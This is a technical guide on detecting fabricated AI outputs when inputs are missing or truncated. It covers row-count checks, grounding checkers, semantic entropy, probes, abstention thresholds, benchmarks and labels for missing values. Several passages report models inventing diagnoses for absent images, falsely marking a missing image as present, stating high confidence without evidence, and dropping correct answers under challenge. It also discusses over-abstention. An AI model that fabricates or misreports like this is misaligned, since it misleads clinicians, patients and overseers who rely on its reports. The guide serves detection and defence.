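Partial data needs a separate check, because each row looks valid on its own. The code has to learn how many rows to expect, for example from a separate count query, and compare that number with the rows received. Suppose the sales table has 40 rows and the read returned 20. The model would then receive this instead of the rows:

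```json
{
  "status": "error",
  "reason": "incomplete_result",
  "rows_expected": 40,
  "rows_received": 20,
  "data_as_of": "2026-12-04"
}
```

Neither team tested comparing row counts, but this check detects the fault that the four-stage checker missed. The code should make the comparison itself and withhold the rows when the task needs a total. Passing on the partial data with a warning is riskier, as the truncated historical texts show. Doing so can still be reasonable when part of the data is useful alone, such as the first pages of a contract, provided the software adds its own notice to the final output.

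An empty result needs at least two codes, one for a completed search that found no record and another for a search that did not finish. A value withheld under a privacy rule needs a third, so that staff can tell a real restriction from one the AI system invented.

The status line then provides a second check. The deployer's software should stop any answer that is marked `FAILED` or lacks the line, and any answer marked `OK` when the tool's log records an unresolved error. It should remove the line before showing an answer to a user. For document searches, the deployer can give the model the passages next to each match, add an exact-word search that can return no results, and score whether the retrieved text is sufficient before the model answers. For research reports, software can list the pages opened, truncated and refused directly from the log, so the list does not depend on the agent's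 account.

The deployer can test the connection by replaying each of the eight failures for every tool, adding a case with half the rows missing, and running the same requests with intact replies to find checks that are too strict. For example, a one-hour age limit may suit a bank balance, but it would reject nearly every valid record of a patient's blood group.

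## Checking live outputs for fabrication

Some fabrications will get past a well-designed form and careful tool code, so a deployer also needs to check outputs while the system is in use. A live check has to work without knowing the right answer. The methods differ mainly in whether they need the input files, the source text, several answers to the same question, or access to the model's internals. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that methods with more access to the model can score higher but do not reliably do so. It therefore makes sense to start with the methods that need the least.

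### Checks before the model runs

In a completeness check, the deployer's software confirms that each file exists, has the expected size or row count, and carries the right patient number and date. This requires no access to the model or judgement about its text. The software can also catch a blank image, because its pixels all have nearly the same value. If something is missing, the software writes a report saying so instead of calling the model.

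The software should also list the data the model received and store that list with the output. For an agent, which requests data as it works, the software adds to the list with each tool reply. Later checks depend on this list to establish which sources the model had.

A completeness check cannot show whether the model used the image, whether a document contains the answer, or whether the model learned a fact in training.

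### Comparing the output with its sources

A grounding checker tests whether the supplied sources support what the output states. *GSAR* (2026) describes a common design. Software splits the output into single statements, a language model judges whether the sources support each one, and the score is the share of statements that are supported.

Suppose a referral letter reads "Aged 61, cough for three weeks, smoked until 2019", and the clinic's system summarises it as "61-year-old former smoker with a three-week cough and a penicillin allergy". The checker would proceed as follows:

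1. Split the summary into four claims, covering age, smoking, cough and allergy.
2. Search the letter for support. It finds some for the first three claims and none for the allergy.
3. Compute the score, which is 3/4 = 0.75.

The invented allergy could change the patient's treatment, even though a score of 0.75 may sound tolerable. For fields like this one, the deployer should act on any unsupported claim, whatever the overall score.

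*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a simpler check that searches the source for each extracted value, allows near matches, and tests whether related figures add up. Even comparing numbers is difficult. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) included a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source, which caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones.

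Their checker, which they sell, sends each part of a claim to two or three models and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of supported claims a checker accepts and the percentage of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing would score 50%.

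| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| One of its models alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |

The best competing system on the public leaderboard in November 2026 also scored 79.5%, so the best checkers still miss roughly a quarter of unsupported claims. Results also vary with the material. GauntletScore reached 90.6% on one of the benchmark's 11 datasets but only 60.0% on another, which consists of questions written by experts. The other leading systems did no better on that dataset. On summaries of full-length news articles, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims.

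Specialised checkers can score higher. *FinGround* (2026) reports an F1 score of 91.4% for its checker on financial answers. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of fabrications caught, so it is not comparable with balanced accuracy. The checker was weakest on numerical claims, at 88.1%.

A grounding checker also needs the right source. If the clinic's X-ray upload fails and the checker gets only the patient's age and symptoms, it should flag "shadowing in the right lower lobe" as unsupported. But the phrase will pass if the checker's source is the model's own description of the missing X-ray. A total computed from half a sales table will also pass, as it did with the four-stage checker.

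### Asking the same question several times

A deployer with no source to check an answer against can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Comparing the wording would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues measured how far the answers differ in meaning (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024).

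Their software samples ten answers and groups those that imply each other. If p is the share of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the groups and the unit is the nat. The full method weights answers by the model's own probabilities, but this version needs only the text and performs about as well.

In one of their examples, the model was asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. If six answers in ten named one variant and four the other, the entropy would be −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67 nats. The maximum for two meanings is ln 2 = 0.69, so the choice between variants would be close to a coin toss. Ten matching answers would give an entropy of zero.

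For longer texts, the software splits a passage into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers. Across 30 combinations of model and short-answer task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that contained the answers, so this result mainly concerns knowledge gaps.

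The method fails when the model has a strong expectation about the answer. In Vohra's test, Claude named melanoma in 94 of 100 runs for a mole picture that nobody had sent. Treating the other six runs as a second meaning gives

−(0.94 ln 0.94 + 0.06 ln 0.06) = 0.23 nats

which is only a third of the maximum, although the model had no evidence at all. Those six runs were the ones that correctly gave no diagnosis, so the honest answers account for all of the entropy. A sample of ten would contain nothing but melanoma 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰), for an entropy of zero. Lowering the alarm threshold would not help much either. A correct answer with one odd reply among ten scores 0.33, so a threshold low enough to catch the melanoma case would flag that answer too. Maps of where image reconstructions differ have the same weakness.

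Farquhar and colleagues state that their method, semantic entropy, does not help with systematic errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested it on wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The gap is partly due to how the errors were selected, since an error that never varies has an entropy of zero. More worryingly, the repeated errors did not become rarer as models grew, while the varying ones did.

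Different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B kept giving one wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did so. A second model is therefore useful for catching errors caused by a knowledge gap. It is probably less useful when an image is missing, because both models have learned the same medical statistics. GPT-5.4's most frequent diagnosis for Vohra's patient was also melanoma.

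For questions about images, changing the input gives a more informative comparison. *VIHD* (2026) samples one set of answers normally and another with parts of the image masked, then combines the two sets before computing the entropy. Simple questions, such as what type of scan an image shows, usually get the same answer either way, so the method treats agreement between the sets differently from disagreement.

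### Stated confidence

The easiest signal to obtain is a confidence figure that the model writes next to its answer. The usual measure of that figure's accuracy is calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, the gap for those answers is 0.2.

A deployer can correct a gap like this by fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), this reduced calibration error from between 0.16 and 0.27 to between 0.005 and 0.032. But a curve fitted on complete inputs is not valid when inputs are incomplete. When *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced pictures with detailed text descriptions, calibration error rose from 0.088 to 0.254 because accuracy fell while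 confidence stayed high.

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested this with 300 questions about videos. With up to 18 frames per video, accepting only answers above a confidence threshold cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, while still answering 63.7% of the questions. With six frames, median confidence stayed at 0.9, but the threshold still helped, since the share of answers accepted fell to 53.7% and their error rate remained about 9%. Six frames were probably still enough to answer many of the questions, so this test involved a much milder loss of information than a failed upload.

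Results are worse when the image is missing altogether. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with breast scans replaced, blanked or removed. The models' confidence did not fall, and sometimes it rose. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a model by hiding its written reasoning before it stated its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as more of the reasoning was hidden, up to three-quarters, then rose when all of it was hidden. A version of the model specially trained for calibration was, if anything, less sensitive to its reasoning.

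Some evidence points the other way. *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026) gradually covered the parts of a picture that a question depended on. It measured the model's confidence using the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, which many commercial services do not reveal. On average, confidence fell from about 0.73 to 0.57 per token, but in 162 of 176 cases it rose at least once as more of the evidence disappeared. This makes the average less useful to a deployer, who has to judge one output at a time.

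A confidence threshold can even remove answers that a deployer should keep. Lotfinia and colleagues took chest X-ray questions that models had answered correctly and covered the relevant area of the image. For Qwen3-VL-32B, average confidence was 82.3 when the answer changed and 93.5 when it stayed the same. A threshold of 90 would tend to reject the answers that relied on the X-ray and keep those that did not.

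### Whether baseless answers give way under pressure

Users often test a doubtful answer by asking "Are you sure?" This would be a simple check for fabrication if models defended answers based on a real image more firmly than answers based on nothing. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conviction Without Evidence* with 60 questions from the Italian medical exam, using either the real image or a white placeholder. They then challenged each answer, either mildly, by asking the model to reconsider, or strongly, by claiming that three specialists agreed on a different option.

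| Challenge | Questions compared | Changed answer, real image | Changed answer, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 56 | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| Three invented specialists | 54 | 94.4% | 98.1% |

There was no sign that answers given without an image changed more easily when challenged. Under the mild challenge, answers based on real images changed slightly more often, though the difference could be due to chance. Under the strong challenge, nearly all answers changed, which left little room for a difference. A second model changed fewer of its answers, 34.2% with the image and 36.8% without it, on 38 questions.

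The sample is small, with 60 questions from one exam in one language, and only four were questions the main model got right with the image but not without it. The data are consistent with a real difference of up to about ten percentage points under the strong challenge.

The evidence that challenging a model does harm is stronger. After ten challenges, the model had changed 100 of its initially correct answers, 99 of them to wrong ones. In one run with a blank placeholder, the model first reported that it could see no heart tracing. Asked to reconsider, it described an irregular rhythm. Two turns later, it reported that the image seemed empty but gave another diagnosis.

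The model's first replies were more useful for detecting fabrication than its persistence. It mentioned that the image was blank on 35 of 60 questions, but still answered 29 of those 35. Software that searched for such remarks could have stopped those answers. However, wording varies, and one of the researchers' early search patterns missed five of six real phrasings. A fixed status line is easier for software to read.

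### Readings of the model's internal states

A probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers inside a model. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the current output is invented. Training a probe requires many outputs that someone has labelled.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score each token as the model writes it, to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details. Claude labelled the training texts using web search, and a human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The probe caught 72% of invented details at a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of genuine ones.

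The probe can also stop an answer before the model finishes it. On short factual questions, this made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing fabrication meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider the method too unreliable for production use. They also did not train it to detect conflicts with a supplied document or false statements that link two real names. Probes detect repeated errors better than semantic entropy does, but Tan and colleagues found that probes also lose accuracy on these errors.

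Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for a different failure, where a model has an image but answers as it would have without one. They ran two open models on the same questions with and without the image. They labelled the reply with the image a mirage if the reply without it gave the same answer in similar words, and genuine if the model declined to answer without the image.

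| Method | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies in the reply, no probe | 65% | 52% |
| Probe on the run with the image | 72% | 61% |
| Probe on the difference between the two runs | 92% | 77% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so the single-run probe detects something that the wording does not reveal, but not enough to rely on. The higher scores in the last row should be read with caution because that probe uses the run without the image, which also determined the label. A deployer willing to run the model twice can compare the two replies directly, without access to the model's internals.

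Developers can use probes, and so can deployers who run open models on their own computers. A clinic that reaches a commercial model over the internet cannot read the model's internal states, but it may be able to pass the outputs through an open model that has a probe. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one open model could check text written by another with only a small loss of accuracy. However, probes did worse on text from larger models, and the study did not test them on text from a closed model.

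### Human review and the base rate

All of these methods produce flags, which a person usually has to interpret. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common fabrication is. Suppose 200 of a system's 10,000 outputs are fabricated, and a check catches 90% of fabrications but also flags 5% of sound outputs. The check would correctly flag 180 outputs and wrongly flag 490, so about 27% of its flags would be correct.

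- 200 outputs are fabricated, and the check flags 180 of them.
- 9,800 outputs are sound, and the check flags 490 of them.
- Of the 670 flags, 180 are right, or 27%.

Nearly three in four flags are false alarms, and 20 fabrications are missed. Reviewing the flags would take about 22 hours at two minutes each. The methods described above would do worse on the same outputs if their published rates held.

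| Check | Fabrications caught | False alarms | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical check | 90% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Best probe of Obeso and colleagues | 72% | 10% | 145 | 980 | 13% |
| GauntletScore | 77% | 18% | 154 | 1,774 | 8% |

Hobbs and Hinson warn that false alarms teach people to ignore a checker. The most effective remedy is to apply the check where fabrication is more common. Suppose half of the 200 fabrications occur among 500 outputs that showed some sign of trouble, such as a retried upload. The hypothetical check would raise 90 true flags and 20 false ones there, so 82% of its flags would be right. The software can identify these outputs from the list of what arrived.

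Requiring two checks to agree also reduces false alarms, but only if the checks fail for different reasons. Semantic entropy and stated confidence would both have passed many of the melanoma diagnoses. A grounding checker and a list of the files received would be a better pair.

Reviewers need to see the original input next to the output, since they can't check a fluent paragraph on its own. They should also see some unflagged outputs. In the example, 20 fabrications remain among 9,330 unflagged outputs, and a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about half the time. The clinic can learn more by adding test cases with known missing images to the queue and counting how many the checks and the reviewers catch. These cases need tags that keep their results out of patients' records.

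### Choosing a check for each kind of gap

| Gap | First check | Second check | Poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input never arrived | File and field check before the model runs | Status line that software reads | Repeated sampling or stated confidence |
| Truncated or damaged input | Size, row count and date | Person compares it with the original | Grounding checker alone |
| Blank field in a record | Search for blanks before software fills them | Search for the quoted source of each value | Stated confidence |
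| Documents lack the answer | Check that the passages are sufficient | Grounding checker | Repeated sampling, if a passage suggests a wrong answer |
| Knowledge gap | Repeated sampling, or a probe on an open model | Second model or an outside source | Completeness check |
| Image arrived but may not have been used | Second run without the image | Person reads the image | Asking "Are you sure?" |

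The second run doubles the computation, so a deployer may want to save it for findings that would change treatment. If the clinic's system reports "normal" both with and without an X-ray, the X-ray may still have supported the answer, because most patients are healthy and "normal" is also the most likely guess without one. Matching answers are a reason for a radiologist to look at the scan, not proof that the finding was invented.

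## Deciding when to answer, estimate or withhold

Once a check has found that information is missing, the system can ask for it, fetch it from elsewhere, give a labelled estimate, pass the case to a person, or withhold the answer. Asking works best when one missing fact would be enough to answer the question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a steroid to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight, which is needed to calculate the dose.

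The best option depends on the setting. The table compares three hypothetical gaps.

| Option | Missing chest X-ray | Missing income on a loan application | Missing genre in a request for a film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Best while staff can still upload the scan again | Good, if the applicant can send proof | One quick question at most |
| Fetch | From the scanner's archive, after matching patient and date | From payroll or tax records, with consent | From the viewing history |
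| Labelled estimate | Background only, since it describes other patients | Enough for a rough quote but not for a decision | Usually best, since a bad guess costs little |
| Pass to a person | A radiologist, if the case is urgent | A loan officer, if the records conflict | Not worth the expense |
| Withhold | Safer than an invented reading if nobody can get the scan | Reasonable until proof arrives, though delay may hurt the applicant | Rarely useful |

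Few tests check whether a model asks for the right missing information. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains a model to abstain and then clarify, notes that earlier benchmarks lack the annotations needed to score the clarification.

### The cost threshold

Some gaps remain after asking and fetching, and the deployer then has to decide whether a possibly wrong answer is better than none. Let b be the benefit of a right answer, c the cost of a wrong one and a the cost of withholding, all in the same units. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average, while withholding is worth −a. Answering is better when

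pb − (1 − p)c > −a, or p > (c − a)/(b + c)

With b = 1, c = 9 and a = 1, the threshold is 8/10 = 0.8. An answer with an 85% chance of being right is worth 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5, which is better than the −1 for withholding it. At 70% it is worth −2, so the system should withhold it. If a bad film suggestion is only as bad as no suggestion, then c = a and the threshold is zero.

Asking the user a question can be better than either answering or withholding. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. If asking loses 0.3 points and raises the chance of being right to 98%, its expected score is 0.98 − 0.18 − 0.3 = 0.5. The system should then answer without asking only when p, its chance of being right, is above 95%.

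The rule depends only on the probability that an answer is right, not on whether any evidence supports it. If 95% of a clinic's patients have clear lungs, a system can answer "normal" without an X-ray and still pass the 0.8 threshold. The check for missing inputs therefore has to come first. Some wrong answers also do more harm than others. A missed pneumonia is usually worse than a false alarm, so "normal" needs a higher threshold than "possible pneumonia".

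### Why the threshold needs calibrated confidence

The system cannot observe p directly, so it relies on a score such as the model's stated confidence. Suppose the stated confidence is 90% for a group of answers, but only 70% of them are right. The system gives them all, because 90% is above the threshold, and loses an average of 2 per answer, when withholding would have lost 1. Underconfidence also causes losses. If the stated confidence is 70% but 95% of the answers are right, the system withholds them and loses 1 per answer, when giving them would have gained an average of 0.5.

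A calibration curve fitted on complete inputs will not correct these errors when an input is missing. For cases with a known gap, the deployer should either fit and test a separate curve or skip the confidence score and withhold the answer.

### Errors against coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, removing right answers as well as wrong ones. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues measured this tradeoff by training two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" a reward r that they varied. In the cost rule, these rewards correspond to b = c = 1 and a = −r, which gives a threshold of (1 + r)/2. The table shows the results for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct.

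| Reward for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, without that option | None | 67.5% | 32.5% | None | 68% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 64% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 82% |

Training with the highest reward cut wrong answers by 22 percentage points and right answers by almost 20, so nearly half of the answers the model withheld would probably have been right. Under the scoring used above (1 point gained for a right answer, 9 lost for a wrong one and 1 lost for withholding), the training is still worthwhile, because it raises the average score per question from −2.25 to −0.86. Withholding every answer would be almost as good, at −1. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and withholding loses 0.3, the original model is better, averaging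 0.35 against 0.25.

The same reward of 0.3 made the other model, Granite-3.3-2B, withhold every answer. On open-ended maths problems, rewards alone did not teach Granite to abstain, because it almost never answered "I don't know" and so rarely earned the reward. Training it first on examples of abstention cut wrong answers from 54% to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%. The test had only about 100 questions, so each figure could be off by ten points.

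### Conformal abstention

A deployer may prefer to fix the error rate and accept whatever coverage results. Conformal methods do this using past cases with known answers:

1. Run the system on n such cases and record each answer's confidence score and whether the answer was right.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers, k, that the system would have given.
3. Use the lowest threshold at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the chosen limit.

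With 999 cases and a limit of 2%, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong answers. The calculation adds one more in case the next case is also an error, which makes 20 in 1,000. On average, the chance that the next case gets a wrong answer is at most 2%. This holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, since poor scores only reduce the share of cases the system answers. The 2% limit applies to all cases, including those where the system withholds an answer, so if it answers 40% of cases, up to 5% of its answers may be wrong.

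The guarantee assumes that the new case and the past cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A failed upload breaks this assumption if every past case had an intact X-ray. The guarantee also applies only to the average across patients, so the error rate can be much higher for a small group of them.

The choice of score still matters, because a score based on a model's agreement with itself will be high for a fabrication that the model repeats every time. Kirichenko and colleagues list *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) among the methods that rely on such agreement.

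### How well models abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Models abstained on nearly all of these questions in one dataset but almost none in MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size made almost no difference. The results may overstate how often models abstain, because the study also counted answers with caveats as abstentions, and these could include fabricated answers.

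Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and giving them more room to reason improved accuracy but generally not abstention. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards definite answers too strongly. The developer of Tülu 3 released a version of the model after each training stage, and abstention fell after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

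Later studies agree. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with their ordinary versions and also attributed the failure to abstain to reasoning training. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models that plan a robot's actions and found that more reasoning effort reduced abstention across the GPT-5.4 family.

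Newer models vary widely in how readily they withhold an answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. It then replaced the right answer to each question with another wrong one. Results from four of the models show the range.

| Model | Withheld, right answer present | Withheld, right answer removed |
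|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only 5.05 percentage points across the eight models, so how often a model abstained depended far more on the model than on whether a right answer was available. Astra's 63.0% abstention rate includes some justified abstentions, since a model that doesn't know the answer is right to decline. Astra was also the most accurate model when it did answer. No expert checked the questions.

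The best models have become much better at plain factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult questions, with instructions that abstaining was better than being wrong. Each model's net score was the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong. Only three models scored above zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question, and the top score was 4.8. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and gets 79% right.

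Those two figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. That share is 4% for two Gemini 4 models, the lowest on the leaderboard. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest share, 8%, so a model doesn't need to know much to guess rarely.

A new model version can also give more right answers and more wrong ones without improving its net score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of questions right, against 65.4% for Fable 5, but guessed on 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, up from 63.6%. The benchmark weights right and wrong answers equally, so the two changes cancelled out. A deployer for whom an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good would have been better off with the older model. Anthropic describes a similar change in Mythos 5.1,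 which abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers.

### Training and prompting models to abstain

Reasoning models often detect that information is missing and then make it up anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes a problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate left out. A model may identify the omission, assume a rate and give an exact price. When Qwen3-4B explicitly identified a missing premise, it still invented an answer more than 40% of the time.

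Li and Gu trained the model on that single problem. They instructed a frozen copy of the model to abstain if the question was unanswerable, then used ten rounds of training to bring the uninstructed model's word choices closer to the copy's. The trained model handled 86.1% of unanswerable questions correctly, up from 47.0% before training and compared with 74.8% for the instruction alone. Over-abstention rose from zero to 3.2%. The benefit vanished when they put the missing rate back into the training problem, so the model was learning from the rate's absence. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, improved much less, from 53.5% to 64.1%. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

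Deployers without that access can combine an instruction with an outside check. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, computes

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

where A is the agreement among three answers, P is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. Software blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. On 50 items and three older OpenAI models, unsupported answers fell from 30–50% of items to 0–4% with both measures. The instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each withhold one of ten answerable items.

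The outside check alone withheld none of the answerable items, but with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini it missed 70% of the cases where two sources disagreed. The model picked one source and repeated it consistently. Even the lowest values in these cases (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) give S = 0.54, just under the limit.

Instructions to abstain work less well when a source is misleading than when the evidence is missing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* replaced the right answer in a passage with a false one, such as a different singer's name. With an instruction to abstain, the three small models it tested answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing. The table shows how often they answered with misleading and with good passages, averaged across models and datasets.

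| Method | Answered despite a misleading passage | Answered with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction to reason about the evidence first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the model's own memory disagrees | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The instruction to check whether the passages contain enough information fails because a false passage can contain enough to answer the question. Under that instruction, 63% of the answers repeated the planted error, which is not strictly fabrication because a source supports it. Comparing the answer with the model's memory caught most errors but withheld answers to 49.8% of the questions that the model could answer correctly. The contradiction check reduced that share to 31.0%. Both methods withhold too many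 correct answers for most uses, and a second independent source would probably be a better check than a small model's memory.

### The case against frequent withholding

A system that often withholds answers leaves people to do the work they bought it for. The cost rule already includes this loss as *a*, but a deployer can easily set *a* too low by counting only the minutes that staff lose. Users may also take the question to another tool that has no checks. Suppose half of them do, and that tool is right 70% of the time. With the earlier values, each of these users loses 2 instead of 1, so the average loss from withholding rises to 1.5 and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.75. This justifies answering somewhat more often, but not filling every gap. The deployer can also reduce *a* directly, for instance by sending the case straight to a radiologist or withholding one field instead of the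 whole report.

Withholding can also affect some groups more than others. If 5% of salaried loan applicants and 30% of self-employed ones lack an income record, a lender that withholds a decision whenever the record is missing will delay self-employed people six times as often. A lower threshold for answering in their cases would replace some delays with wrong decisions, which may hurt them more. The lender would do better to accept other proof, such as tax returns, and give these applicants quick access to a loan officer. It should also measure over-abstention and fabrication for each group, because groups with equal withholding rates can still have different error rates. In Vohra's tests, fabrication rates differed by race.

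## Telling users and buyers what was missing

Whether a system estimates a value, withholds it or passes the case to a person, its users need to know that something was missing. A deployer can mark the individual output, so that the doctor knows this patient's X-ray never arrived. It can also give clinics that may buy the system a standing statement of how often it invents a reading when an X-ray fails to arrive. The marks are still necessary, because a doctor can't work out from a 1% fabrication rate which reading is invented. Buyers need the statement because they can't learn from the marks how often a mark fails to appear.

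### Labels that travel with the value

Labels should distinguish at least four cases. A value is measured if a person or instrument recorded it, estimated if software calculated it from other data, and inferred if a person or model concluded it from evidence such as a letter. If there is no value, the label should be "missing", with the reason. Bahamonde (2026) points out in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* that medical notes already keep observation, inference and verification separate. The label needs its own field beside the value, because software that copies a number into another system usually won't copy a written caveat with it.

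A deployer can borrow reasons for missing data from FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that the organisation HL7 maintains for exchanging health records. HL7's *ValueSet data-absent-reason* (2022) lists 15 codes for absent data, including these six.

| Code | Meaning | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| `error` | A system or workflow fault made the information unavailable | The X-ray upload failed |
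| `not-performed` | Nobody carried out the test | The patient left before the X-ray |
| `temp-unknown` | The value may become known later | The X-ray is waiting in a queue |
| `not-asked` | The workflow never produced the value | Nobody asked about allergies |
| `asked-unknown` | The source does not know | The patient cannot remember |
| `masked` | Security or privacy rules hide the value | Another clinic restricts the record |

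HL7's *CodeSystem* (2019) says that using the last code, `masked`, may itself breach confidentiality, presumably because it reveals that information is being withheld.

Statistical agencies also label the values they fill in. SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025), which agencies use when they exchange data, has one flag for a figure that the sending agency estimated and another for one that the receiving agency imputed. AI systems need the same distinction, since either the hospital's import software or the model may have filled a gap, and whoever corrects the record has to know which. However, where the flag is optional, SDMX lets users assume that an unflagged value is "normal", so a fabrication that nobody noticed would count as sound data. *Handling missing observed values*, from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), describes a stricter tool that accepts a blank only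 if a status column explains it. A deployer could go further and reject any value, blank or not, that arrives without a label.

Flagging individual values also lets users exclude the ones that were filled in. In one file of US census records, IPUMS's *Occupation (Census) Allocation Flag* marks 262,253 of about 2.8 million entries as "allocated", meaning the census office filled them in. That is 9.3%, but the total probably includes children and others with no job to report, so the share among workers would be higher.

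A label that shows only that AI was involved is much less useful, because a real X-ray reading and an invented one would carry the same label. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide in trial use, requires such a label on every record that AI has influenced and allows one on individual fields. The guide's optional provenance record is more informative because it can list the data the AI received, and so show what was missing. HL7 describes the labels as declarations by the system that produced the data, and the guide provides no way to detect a false one. The deployer's software should therefore write the labels from its own list of files received, since a model may mark a missing image as present, as Claude did in Vohra's test.

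A confidence score cannot replace a label either. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave the same numeric confidence for a patient unlike any in their training data as for a textbook case.

Here is one invented patient record before and after labelling.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 38.1 °C | 38.1 °C. Measured at 09:10. |
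| Weight | 70 kg | 70 kg. Estimated from height and sex; do not use for dosing. |
| Smoking | Former | Former. Inferred by AI from the referral letter: "smoked until 2019". |
| Allergies | None | Missing. Nobody asked. |
| Chest X-ray | Patchy shadowing, right lower lobe | Missing. The upload failed at 09:14; please send the scan again. |

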